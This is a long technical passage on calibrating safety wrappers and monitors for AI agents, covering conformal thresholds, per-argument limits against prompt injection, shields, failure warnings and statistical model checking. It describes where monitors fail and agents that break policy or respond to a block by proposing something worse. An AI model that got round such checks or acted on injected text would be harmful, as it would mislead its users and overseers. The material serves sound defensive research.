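This guarantee is also an average, so the threshold from one set of 99 episodes can be poor. Suppose the agent proposes a violation in 3% of episodes. There is a 4.9% chance that none of the 99 contains one. In that case, every threshold gives zero failures on those episodes, so the rule picks the most lenient one and the wrapper allows everything. The failure rate is then 3%, three times the target.

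A harder problem is that the firm has to know how each episode would have ended at each candidate threshold, and it can't learn this from a log of the unwrapped agent. Ray's proof assumes that a stricter threshold never turns a clean episode into a failed one. This is true if the agent's later proposals don't depend on blocks, but an agent that responds to a block by proposing something worse breaks the assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the basic rule gives no protection without this assumption. For any target, there are losses for which the rule's expected loss is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

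They also give a repair, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. Suppose an episode is clean at a threshold of 70. At 50, the wrapper blocks an email, but the agent rewords it and the new version gets through. At 30, the wrapper blocks both versions. The repaired loss counts the episode as a failure at 70 as well as at 50. This restores the guarantee, but the firm has to run every episode at every candidate threshold and may end up with a stricter wrapper than it needs. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with repairing the average loss curve, which avoids taking the worst case for each episode but has a guarantee only in the limit of large calibration sets.

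The firm could also test a short list of thresholds with live episodes, as in *Learn then Test*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, it would need 299 episodes without a failure at each threshold, or more if some fail. Three thresholds would take about 900 episodes, but the measured failure rate would reflect what the agent does after the wrapper blocks it.

### Thresholds that block everything

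Ray's study of 23 judges shows how badly calibration can go with too few violations. It used the 132 instructions described earlier, 35 of which were violations. Ray split the instructions in half 500 times, set each judge's threshold on one half, and measured the errors on the other. With a 5% target for the miss rate, all 23 judges got a threshold that blocks everything.

Splitting the violations in half fully explains the 5% result. Half of 35 is 17 or 18, and the rule needs 19. Three more violations would have put 19 in each half. Without them, even a perfect judge would have had to block everything, so the result doesn't measure the quality of these judges. Ray gives the same explanation in an appendix.

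They might not have made the wrappers much more useful, though. With a 10% target, the rule already works with 17 or 18 violations, and it sets the threshold at their lowest score. For one judge, the open model Gemma-2-9B, this gave a miss rate of 1.0% and a false-block rate of 78% (95% interval 66% to 90%). With 19 violations and a 5% target, the threshold would again have been the lowest score, so the false-block rate would probably have been about as high. A bigger calibration set would help more, because the threshold could then be set above a few unusually low scores.

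The miss rate of 1.0% is well below the 5% to 6% that the rank argument gives for 17 or 18 untied scores. Ties are probably the reason, because the judges gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100 and the wrapper also blocks calls that score exactly at the threshold.

With a 20% target, the same judge's miss rate was 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so Ray doesn't count this as evidence that the judge meets the target. Testing all 23 judges at four targets gave 92 results. In 24 of them the threshold blocked everything, in 26 the upper limit was within the target, and in the other 42 only the point estimate was.

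The size of the trade-off for a low miss rate depends heavily on the judge. In a smaller test, Ray applied the rule to 60 written-out tool calls, with a 10% target and four language models of different sizes as judges. The figures are averages over 400 splits.

| Judge's parameters | Area under the curve | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.53 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 0.92 | 6.9% | 58% |
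| 7 billion | 0.98 | 6.4% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 0.998 | 3.8% | 4% |

All four models meet the target on average, but only the two larger ones would make a usable wrapper. The smallest barely beats chance and meets the target by blocking everything. The 3-billion-parameter model still blocks more than half of the compliant calls, despite an area under the curve of 0.92. The area averages over all thresholds, whereas a low miss rate depends on the few violations that the judge scores lowest.

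### Separate limits for sensitive arguments

A single threshold for all tool calls treats their arguments alike, even though untrusted text is more dangerous in some than in others. In a payment, its influence on the reference line may be harmless, but it should never determine the account number. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrates a separate threshold for each argument role, such as target (a recipient or an account), credential, command or content. An argument is a violation if untrusted text has changed it against the user's intent. An argument's score measures how much more it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request. If the score is above the threshold for its role, the wrapper restores a trusted value if there is one, and otherwise rejects the call or escalates it.

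Each role also has its own limit, and conformal risk control sets the role's threshold using the arguments with that role. The calibration set includes clean arguments, so the method bounds the share of all arguments in a role that are violations and get through. This share is qβ in the earlier notation, not the miss rate β. The difference is small in the paper's data, where 85% to 94% of the target arguments were attacked. In a deployment where one in a thousand was attacked, a judge that missed every attack would still meet a 1% limit. For such cases, Rahman and colleagues describe a version that calibrates on attacked arguments only.

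Separate limits matter because a rare role can have a high rate even when the overall rate is low. If a role makes up a fraction p of all arguments and the overall rate is at most a, the rate within that role can be as high as a/p. Targets made up about 12% of arguments, so an overall limit of 1% allows a rate of about 8% among targets. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, a single limit of 10% gave an overall rate of 2.9%, but every attacked target argument got through.

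The 1/(n + 1) term now applies to each role separately. The calibration sets had between 145 and 531 target arguments, depending on the model that ran the agent, so a 1% limit was possible for targets. They had at most 22 credentials, so no limit below 4.3% was possible for credentials alone. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands, so the 1% limit is guaranteed only for the pool as a whole, although none of the attacked credentials got through in their tests.

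To test the method on unfamiliar tools, Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four task types and tested on the fourth. Repeating this for each task type with six models gave 24 combinations. The requirement was that at most 2% of target arguments were violations that got through. The separate limits met it in all 24 combinations, with a worst result of 1.5%. A single conformal limit for the whole call met it in 12, and fixed thresholds for each role, without conformal calibration, met it in 19.

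The 24 successes are good empirical evidence, but the theorem does not guarantee them because the new task type is not exchangeable with the other three. Some of the advantage over a single threshold may also come from a stricter limit, since the paper's general set-up uses 10% for whole-call methods and 2% for target arguments. In a comparison at a common 1% limit, the single-threshold methods still did worse. Each either let through too many target violations with at least one model or cut task completion to as little as 0.4%. However, the judge in that comparison had access to the attacker's text, which a real judge would not have.

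The separate limits also interfere with more legitimate work. Across the six models, the wrapper altered or blocked 30.6% of clean arguments with separate limits and 16.4% with the single limit. If the wrapper rejected every flagged call, the agent completed 9.9% of tasks with separate limits, 27.4% with the single limit, and 35.1% with no wrapper. If it restored trusted values instead, the agent completed 25.2% with separate limits and 35.0% with the single limit. These figures come from replaying recorded episodes, so they leave out anything the agent would have done after a block.

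### Violations among the calls that get through

The firm's customers may care less about the miss rate than about the share of emails they receive that break the rule. If 2% of calls are violations, a wrapper that blocks nothing has a miss rate of 100%, but only 2% of the calls it allows are violations, so it would meet a 5% limit on this share.

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, bound a share of this kind with high probability. Their gate sends each query either to a cheap language model or to one that costs 24.5 times as much. A simple classifier scores the query, and they set the threshold using the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a binomial probability. They aim for the cheap model to fail on at most a fraction α of the queries it receives, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. In tests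 on school mathematics and general knowledge, with α ranging from 5% to 50%, the gate met its limits within the tolerance δ. With a threshold tuned on validation data without the interval, the failure rate exceeded the limit on the mathematics questions. A wrong answer is less serious than a leaked email, but the firm could apply the same calculation to calls that people have labelled.

For this kind of limit, there is a minimum share of calls that any wrapper has to block. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives it for language models that may withhold an answer. Let μ be the average loss when the model answers everything, α the highest acceptable average loss among the answers it gives, and M the largest possible loss. Suppose the model answers a fraction p of the time. Those answers contribute at most αp to μ, and the withheld ones at most M(1 −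 p). So μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), which rearranges to

fraction withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α)

whenever μ is greater than α. Kotte's example is a model with 72 billion parameters that picks out names in news text. Its average loss is 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. To bring this down to 0.10, it has to withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its answers. A smaller model with a loss of 0.42 has to withhold at least 35.6%.

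For a wrapper, μ is the share of proposed calls that are violations, and M is 1. If 2% of the assistant's calls are violations and the firm wants at most 0.5% among those that get through, the wrapper has to block at least 1.5% of calls. The airline agent that Yu and colleagues tested broke the policy on 66.3% of its state-changing calls, on the strict reading. A wrapper would have to block at least 64.5% of the agent's state-changing calls to bring the violation rate among the rest down to 5%. A better agent could lower that figure, but a better judge or a larger calibration set could not.

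These minimums assume a judge that ranks every violation above every compliant call. A real judge also blocks some compliant calls, so it must block more than the minimum, and the uncertainty from a finite calibration set raises the number further. Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, using the fixed-list version of *Learn then Test* with three different statistical bounds. At strict targets, the simplest bound certified 51 of them and the best certified 80. Most of the failures were on tasks where the average loss was far above the target. On one set of factual questions, for example, the average loss was 0.80, so a target of 0.10 would have required the models to withhold at least 78% of their answers.

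## Conformal regions for states and whole trajectories

The thresholds in the previous section turn one score into one decision. A wrapper can also consider several possible situations. Suppose the firm's owner writes "the printer's bill looks fine", and the assistant proposes to pay it. She may have approved the payment, or she may only have been commenting on the amount. Paying is a violation in the second case, but an email asking what she meant is acceptable in both, so a wrapper that considers both readings can block the payment and allow the email. Conformal prediction can supply such a set of possible states, with a known probability that it contains the true one. It can also supply a set of possible futures, which lets a wrapper act before a violation is close.

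### Actions that are safe in every possible state

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues build a wrapper of this kind for a simulated aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. They begin with an agent that always knows its exact state. Their shield needs a model of how each action changes the state. It uses this model to compute σ(s, a), the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within the next few steps if it takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if σ(s, a) is at most a chosen limit λ.

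An agent with a camera has only an estimate of its state. Scarbro and colleagues therefore apply split conformal prediction to the neural network that estimates the state from images, so that it returns a set of states containing the true state with probability at least 1 − α. The shield allows an action only if σ(s, a) ≤ λ for every state s in the set.

For an agent that knows its exact state, the paper proves a bound on the whole episode. Let H be the number of steps. If the agent always has at least one allowed action, it reaches an unsafe state with probability at most

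1 − (1 − λ)^H.

The proof bounds the risk one step at a time. The probability σ(s, a) includes the case where the next state is unsafe, so an allowed action leads immediately to an unsafe state with probability at most λ. The agent therefore stays safe for one step with probability at least 1 − λ. The shield applies the same limit in whichever state the agent reaches, so the agent stays safe for two steps with probability at least (1 − λ)² and for H steps with probability at least (1 − λ)^H.

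Over 20 steps, a per-step limit λ of 5% gives a bound of 64%, and a limit of 1% gives 18%. To keep the failure rate below 5%, λ has to be 0.256% or less.

The formula looks like the earlier one for the miss rate, 1 − (1 − qβ)^H, which needed independent steps. The shield's bound doesn't need independence, because λ limits the risk in every state the agent can reach, whatever happened before. A shield with a small λ would rule out the earlier example in which every episode had exactly one violation, at a random step. In that example, an agent that reached step 20 without a violation was certain to commit one there.

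Looking further ahead does not improve the bound. Suppose the agent can choose at every step between a completely safe action and one that fails with probability λ. The shield allows the risky action because the agent could act safely from then on. An agent that takes the risky action at all 20 steps fails with probability exactly 1 − (1 − λ)^20, however many steps the shield looks ahead.

### Stuck states

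The proof assumes that the agent never reaches a state where the shield blocks every action, which Scarbro and colleagues call a stuck state. A shield can lead an agent into one. Suppose the shield checks five steps ahead, and an action leads to a state from which failure is unavoidable in six steps. The shield finds no failure within five steps, so it allows the action. One step later, every action leads to failure within five steps, so the shield blocks them all. Scarbro and colleagues show that the probability of getting stuck can be arbitrarily close to 1, so it has no general bound below 1.

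Some earlier shields avoid the problem by comparing each action with the safest one available in the same state. They always leave the agent at least one action, but they give no bound for the episode, because even the safest action may be very dangerous.

Getting stuck is more likely with a set of possible states than with a single known state. If the aircraft could be at either the left or the right edge of the taxiway, neither a left turn nor a right turn is safe in both cases. The aircraft can stop and call a person. The email assistant can usually do the same, although stopping halfway through a batch of payments may cause other problems. If stopping is always possible and harmless, the firm can count it as an allowed action, and the bound then also covers episodes that end this way.

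### Why conformal perception does not extend the bound

When the agent observes its state through a camera, an allowed action is guaranteed to have risk at most λ only if the prediction set contains the true state. Conformal prediction gives the probability of this for images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images. But the shield changes which states the agent visits, and so which images it sees. In the paper's method, the initial calibration data come from an unshielded agent that picks actions at random.

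A similar change could affect the firm's assistant. Suppose the prediction set contains the owner's true meaning for 99% of plain messages and 60% of ambiguous ones. If 5% of the calibration messages are ambiguous, the set is right 97% of the time. Now suppose the shield blocks some payments, the assistant asks the owner about them, and she replies in a hurry. If this raises the share of ambiguous messages to 30%, the set is right only 87% of the time, although the classifier hasn't changed.

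The firm could collect calibration data with the shield switched on, but those data would change the prediction sets, which would change the shield and the agent's behaviour again. Scarbro and colleagues suggest repeating this cycle. They leave to future work any bound for a whole episode, and even the question of whether the cycle can establish the guarantee for a single step.

Even if the two distributions matched, the length of the episode would matter. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of 20 sets misses the true state can be as high as 20α. At α = 0.5%, the strictest level in the paper, this adds 10 percentage points to the bound on the failure rate.

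Another approach is to adjust the sets while the system runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this for a filter that switches to a safer policy when the range of predicted safety values looks dangerous. They prove that the share of wrong ranges stays below a chosen limit in the long run, which they call a soft guarantee. In simulations, their filter had fewer violations than one with a fixed switching threshold. But this guarantee doesn't limit the errors in any particular 20-step episode.

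### The taxiing results

Scarbro and colleagues used a small wheeled robot in a simulator instead of an aircraft. They took 5,500 images of the taxiway from random positions and kept 15% for calibration. The network had to recognise 15 states, one for each combination of five positions and three headings. The robot could go straight, left or right, and each command had a 10% chance of producing one of the other two movements.

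They computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing within 30 steps from a probabilistic model, rather than measuring them by driving the robot. In the model, a table gives the chance of each prediction set in each true state. The results are therefore exact for the model, but their accuracy for the real robot depends on how well the table describes the camera and the network.

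The conformal shield generally failed less often than a shield that relied on the network's single best guess. At a conformal level of 95%, the robot also finished more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, failures fell further, but the robot got stuck so often that it finished fewer runs than with the ordinary shield. Some of the reduction in failures therefore came from runs that ended early, so the failure rate for such a shield should be reported with the rate of stuck runs.

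The episode bound would not have helped here, because even with perfect perception, the strictest shield in the experiment (λ = 10%) gives a bound of 88% over 20 steps.

### An episode as one calibration point

The firm can use a set of possible futures to anticipate how an episode will go. Suppose the assistant works through a pile of invoices, and the total it pays in an episode must stay below $5,000. An exact gate can block the payment that would break this rule, but by then the assistant may have paid half the pile. The firm wants a warning at the start. It has a program that uses the invoices in the pile to predict the running total after each of the 20 calls, and it needs to know how far to trust the predictions.

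The 20 errors in an episode depend on each other, so they can't serve as 20 separate calibration points. The firm can instead reduce each past episode to one number, its largest error:

R = max over t of |actual total after call t − predicted total after call t|.

With 99 past episodes and α = 10%, the conformal cutoff is the 90th smallest value of R, say $400. If a new episode is exchangeable with the 99, its R is at most $400 with probability at least 90%. Whenever R is at most $400, the running total stays within $400 of its predicted path at every call. The calls within an episode can depend on each other in any way, because the guarantee only requires whole episodes to be exchangeable.

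The alternative is to calibrate each call separately and split the allowed error rate among them. Each of the 20 intervals gets an error rate of 0.5%, so by the union bound the error rate for the episode is at most 10%. This needs at least 199 calibration episodes, compared with 9 for the largest-error method.

Splitting can also make the region wider. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100, and there is plenty of data. If an episode has the same error at every call, the largest-error method gives a region of ±$164 and splitting gives ±$281. If the errors are independent, the regions are almost the same size, at ±$279 and ±$281.

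Splitting lets the width differ from call to call, which matters because predictions usually get worse further ahead. The largest-error method can do this too if the firm first divides each error by its typical size at that call, estimated from separate data. If the typical size is $10 at the first call and $200 at the last, a conformal cutoff of 2 gives a region of ±$20 at the first call and ±$400 at the last.

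### From a region to a rule

Engineers often use signal temporal logic to write rules about quantities that change over time. Each formula has a robustness value, which is positive if the rule holds and negative if it fails. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) describes this value as the largest disturbance that leaves the verdict unchanged. For a condition at one moment, such as "the total is below $5,000", robustness is the margin, so a total of $4,300 has a robustness of $700. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of two values.

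A region around the predicted path gives a lower bound on robustness. Suppose the predicted total peaks at $4,300 and the region is ±$400. Every path in the region stays at or below $4,700, so its robustness for the $5,000 rule is at least $300. If the predicted peak is $4,800 instead, the lower bound is −$200, and the wrapper can ask the owner before any money moves.

The same region works for other rules. If a discount requires the total to reach $3,000 at some point, the predicted peak of $4,300 gives a robustness of at least $900. Both lower bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 90%, because both follow from the same region. For longer formulas, *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) combines bounds for the individual conditions step by step through the formula.

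Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, call this approach indirect, because it first builds regions for future states and then derives the robustness. Their direct method applies conformal prediction to the robustness itself. Each calibration episode gets the score

R = robustness of the predicted path − robustness of the actual path,

and with c as the conformal cutoff, the true robustness of a new episode is at least its predicted robustness minus c, with probability at least 1 − α. This ignores errors that don't affect the rule. If a prediction is $900 off after call 3, when the assistant has spent little, but correct at the peak, the largest error is $900 and the direct score is zero. The disadvantage is that the cutoff holds for one rule only, so a new rule requires new scores, though not a new predictor. Lindemann and colleagues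 demonstrate both methods on a simulated F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car.

The 90% holds across all episodes, but not necessarily among those the wrapper clears. Suppose the wrapper clears an episode when the lower bound is positive. A cleared episode can break the rule only if the bound was wrong, so at most 10% of all episodes are both cleared and in violation. If the wrapper clears only one episode in five, up to half of the cleared episodes could break the rule. Lindemann and colleagues note that their probabilities are unconditional, even though the prediction uses what has happened so far. The calculation also assumes only one prediction per episode. If the wrapper predicts again after every call, the score has to be the worst error over all those predictions, or the firm has to split α between them.

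Cairoli and colleagues predict robustness directly from the current state, without first predicting a path. They train a neural network to estimate a low and a high quantile of the robustness, then use conformal calibration to correct the interval between them. They predict that the rule will hold if the interval is entirely above zero, and that it will be violated if the interval is entirely below zero. If the interval includes zero, the prediction is uncertain. Unlike a fixed ±$400, the interval can be narrow in predictable states and wide in others. The state has to include everything relevant to the future, which for an email assistant would mean the conversation so far.

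Calibration cannot supply information the predictor lacks. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot tilt an opaque bottle full of rice. A predictor that used only camera images put the risk of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A predictor that also used a touch sensor made this mistake for only one movement. Calibrating the camera-only system made the robot safer but more cautious, because a predictor that can't distinguish a full bottle from an empty one has to rate both as dangerous.

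### Warning before a failure

Many monitors give a warning instead of a region. The bound they offer depends on which past runs set the threshold.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrates on failures only. People mark the states in which a robot's behaviour has become unsafe, and the monitor gives an alert whenever the robot comes close to one of them. Conformal calibration sets the distance that counts as close, so that the monitor misses a new error state with probability at most ε. This limit applies to whole runs without a union bound, because the monitor misses a failed run only if it gives no alert at any step, including the last one, when the robot is in the error state, and the probability of no alert at that step is already at most ε.

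The share of all runs that fail without an alert is at most ε times the share of runs that fail. If 20% of runs fail and ε is 5%, at most 1% of all runs fail without an alert.

The alert may come only at that last step, though. This is early enough for a gate that holds an email until the check is complete, but too late for a drone about to hit a wall or a person who needs a minute to read the log. *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the lead time. Its wrapper warns of failures by an already trained policy, and the paper proves that the rate of failures without a warning at least that far ahead stays below a limit the user sets. The proof holds for any policy, provided the calibration and test episodes are exchangeable.

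The firm could get a bound of this kind from the rule for whole episodes in the previous section. Suppose it wants three calls' notice of a violation. An episode then counts as a loss if it contains a violation and the warning score did not cross the threshold at least three calls earlier. For a violation at call 12, the first warning must come by call 9. Lowering the threshold never delays the first warning, so making the wrapper stricter never increases the loss, as conformal risk control requires.

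A wrapper could meet any such limit by warning at the start of every episode, so Katz and colleagues train theirs to keep false alarms low. In small problems where they could compute the lowest possible false-alarm rate, their wrapper came close to it. They also tested the training in simulations of a walking humanoid and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. When they broke exchangeability, the rate of failures without warning rose, in what they call "relatively graceful degradation". This result comes from those simulations, and the theorem does not limit how much the rate could rise in other cases.

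For language-model agents, a longer notice period also has a drawback. *PrefixGuard* (2026) found that training a monitor to predict further ahead gave earlier warnings but did not consistently catch more failures. Its monitors are trained on the final outcomes of agents' episodes and have no conformal guarantee.

A warning also prevents nothing by itself. The bound covers failures that arrive without notice, and the failure rate includes those that happen despite it. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a condition for when it helps to intervene. Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the probability that intervening rescues an episode that would have failed, and d the probability that it ruins one that would have succeeded. Intervening prevents pr failures per episode on average and causes (1 − p)d, so it helps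 only if

p > d/(r + d).

With r = 40% and d = 10%, intervening helps overall only if the agent fails in more than 20% of episodes. The paper recommends estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. That may be too few for a reliable agent, since 100 tasks at a 5% failure rate contain only about five failures from which to estimate r. The calculation also treats all failures as equally serious, but the firm might accept several ruined bookings to prevent one leak of personal data.

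### Calibrating on successes only

Some developers have no failures to calibrate on. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, argue that causing failures on purpose would endanger the robot and the people around it, and that nobody could collect examples of every kind of failure. Their monitor scores how unfamiliar the camera images are and how undecided the policy is between different movements, and gives an alarm when both scores exceed their thresholds. The thresholds vary over the run, and conformal calibration on successful runs sets them so that a new successful run exceeds them with at most a chosen probability.

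This bounds false alarms but not missed failures, because the calibration contains no information about how failed runs score. Requiring both scores to be high makes false alarms rarer, but can only reduce the number of failures the monitor catches.

Random scores show how little each kind of calibration guarantees on its own. The table assumes a 10% limit, plenty of data and, in the last row, an agent that fails in 5% of runs.

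| Runs used for calibration | What the limit covers | Possible result with random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | False alarms among successful runs | The monitor misses 90% of failures |
| Failed runs | Missed failures among failed runs | 90% of successful runs get an alarm |
| All runs | Failures without warning among all runs | The monitor never gives a warning |

All three monitors meet their limits, so a reader needs the other error rate as well, measured on separate data.

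Whether a false-alarm limit applies to each step or to the whole run also matters. *Foresight* (2026) calibrates on whole successful runs and limits the probability of a false alarm at any point in a run. *AEGIS* (2026) calibrates on single steps early in the run and limits the probability to 10% per step. At that rate, a successful run of 20 steps would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm if the steps were independent.

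Even the false-alarm bound holds only if new successful runs resemble the ones used for calibration. *FailureSpot* (2026) calibrates on successful runs of familiar tasks and tests on unfamiliar ones, where the theorem no longer applies. The firm would face the same problem. Calibrating on its clean episodes of routine invoices could bound how often the monitor interrupts routine work, but not how often it interrupts a new kind of task.

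## Counting failures in complete runs

Conformal thresholds limit particular wrapper errors, such as allowing a violation or warning too late. The firm still needs the failure rate of the whole assistant, which also depends on what the agent does after a block. It can estimate this rate by statistical model checking, which means running complete episodes with the wrapper on and counting the ones that contain a violation.

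### The procedure

A conventional model checker computes the exact probability of a failure by checking every state the system can reach. Most realistic systems have too many states for this. Younes and Simmons (2002), in *Probabilistic verification of discrete event systems using acceptance sampling*, proposed running random simulations instead and applying a statistical test to the results, with two parameters that limit the probability of a wrong verdict. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, used simulations to estimate the probability itself, and calculated in advance how many they needed.

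For the firm, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the wrapped system, including the model, the prompt, the wrapper and its threshold.
2. Choose the number of episodes n, then draw n tasks at random from the population, with a new random seed for each.
3. Run each episode from a fresh copy of the mailbox and the accounts, until it ends or reaches the limit of 20 proposals.
4. Check each finished log against the rule, and count the episodes x that contain a violation.
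5. Compute an upper limit on the failure rate from x and n.

The seed controls the randomness in the simulated environment, such as the order in which emails arrive. The firm must also decide beforehand how to treat episodes that crash or hang. Leaving them out could hide failures if the assistant tends to hang in the same situations where it breaks the rule. Counting each one as a violation keeps the upper limit valid.

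None of the steps requires a formal model of the assistant, and the number of episodes needed depends only on the claim, not on how complicated the system is. A firm that can't generate new episodes can still analyse logs of the wrapped system. But as *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* points out, only someone who can run the system on demand can fully control the probability of a wrong conclusion.

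### Two ways to compute the limit

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Uddin and Bauer used to set their gate's threshold, extends the zero-failure bound to tests with failures. Its upper limit u is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to x.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. At any failure rate above u, x or fewer failures would have probability below δ, so the test rejects those rates. With x = 0, the sum has a single term and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Statistical software computes u as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. A two-sided interval replaces δ with δ/2 in the upper limit, and its lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would have probability δ/2.

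The firm can therefore plan a test that tolerates a few failures. Each of these plans supports the claim "below 1%" at 95% confidence:

| Episodes | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% |

A good assistant is less likely to fail a longer test by bad luck. The firm has to pick its plan before the test, because extending a failed test of 299 episodes to 473 would give a bad assistant two chances to pass.

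A simpler bound comes from Masashi Okamoto, who proved in 1959 that the observed share of failures differs from the true rate by ε or more in a given direction with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives the upper limit

u = x/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Many authors call this the Hoeffding bound, after a more general inequality from 1963. It is easy to compute but needs far more data when failures are rare. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, n must be at least ln 20/(2 × 0.01²), or 14,979. Even with that many episodes, the bound supports a claim of "below 1%" only if none of them fails.

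| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean episodes, Clopper–Pearson | Clean episodes, Okamoto |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 150 million |

Okamoto's margin is the same for every failure rate, so it has to be wide enough for a rate of 50%, where the number of failures varies most. In 299 episodes, that number has a standard deviation of 8.6 if the rate is 50%, but only 1.7 if the rate is 1%.

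The difference is smaller when nothing is assumed about the failure rate. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) that a two-sided estimate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with Okamoto's bound and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson. They recommend Clopper–Pearson and advise against using Okamoto's bound for probabilities.

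### Intervals that are wrong too often

Both methods are sound, meaning that their coverage is at least the stated confidence, whatever the true rate is. Coverage is the share of intervals that would contain the true rate if many testers repeated the same test. Several popular intervals lack this guarantee, and their coverage can fall especially far short when failures are rare.

The Wald interval, which most textbooks teach first, treats the observed share of failures p̂ as if it followed a normal distribution. Its upper limit is

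p̂ + z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided limit at 95% confidence. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 1% and the firm runs 299 episodes. If none fails, the margin is zero and the upper limit is 0%. If one fails, the upper limit is 0.88%. Both limits are too low, and the probability of seeing no failures or one is 20%. The firm would be wrong four times as often as it claimed.

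The Wilson interval avoids the zero margin by using the spread expected at each candidate rate instead of the observed rate. With no failures, its one-sided upper limit is z²/(n + z²), which drops below 1% after 268 clean episodes. But an assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 6.8% chance of completing 268 episodes without a failure, so the risk of wrongly claiming a rate below 1% exceeds the intended 5%.

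These intervals are popular partly because their coverage is about right on average over all possible failure rates. Budde and colleagues reject this standard because each system has only one failure rate. The firm's assistant should have a rate close to zero, so good coverage for systems that fail half the time doesn't make its interval reliable.

Many specialist tools use unsound intervals anyway. Budde and colleagues looked at the default methods of 11 statistical model checkers. Eight could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs. Five of these used a sound method, and three of the five used Okamoto's bound. Ten tools could set the number of runs automatically to reach a requested precision, but only two of them used a sound method.

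The same problem arises if the firm wants to bound an average loss in dollars instead of a failure rate. Suppose one episode in 1,000 loses $5,000 and the others lose nothing, so the average loss is $5. The chance of seeing no loss in 500 episodes is 61%, and if that happens, the usual normal interval runs from $0 to $0. In a similar example with 500 runs, Budde and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true average only 39% of the time.

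Their benchmark tests gave less extreme results. For each of 44 cases, they computed 5,000 normal intervals for the average reward, each from 1,000 runs. Coverage was significantly below 95% in ten cases, with a low of 90.8%. Coverage never fell short of 95% with Hoeffding's inequality or with a second sound method, which puts a confidence band around the whole distribution of outcomes.

Sound methods for bounding the average loss require a known maximum loss per episode. If an exact gate caps the loss at $5,000 per episode, 500 episodes without a loss show that losses occur in fewer than 0.60% of episodes, so the average loss is below $30. Without a cap, no number of episodes can give an upper limit on the average, because a loss too rare to appear in the test could be large enough to dominate it.

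### Learned agents and language models

Many statistical model checkers require a formal description of the system, which nobody has for a neural network's decisions. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) formally describes only the environment, as a list of the possible actions in each state and the probabilities of their results. Whenever the simulation reaches a choice, the network chooses the action. Only the environment's randomness remains, so the checker can sample runs as usual.

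They tested this on a game in which a network steers a car around a track drawn on a grid. Each attempt to change the car's speed has a 20% chance of failing. They estimated the probability of crashing from each starting cell to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence. On the smallest track the probability was mostly below 10%, but on the two larger tracks it exceeded 50% over much of the map.

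Further training could make a network perform worse from parts of the map. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one network's average score rose slightly, as did its overall chance of reaching the goal, but its chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 25%. An update to the firm's model could likewise improve average performance while making one kind of task more dangerous.

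To check for this, the firm could set a separate limit for invoices, bookings and complaints. If it wants 95% confidence that all three failure rates are below 1%, it can allow each claim an error probability of 5%/3. That takes 408 clean episodes per task type, or 1,224 in total.

*PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, also removed the need for a formal environment. The tool works with any simulation that uses Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for training agents. The user writes a function that takes a finished run and returns 1 or 0, so the firm could use the tool with a simulated mailbox and bank account.

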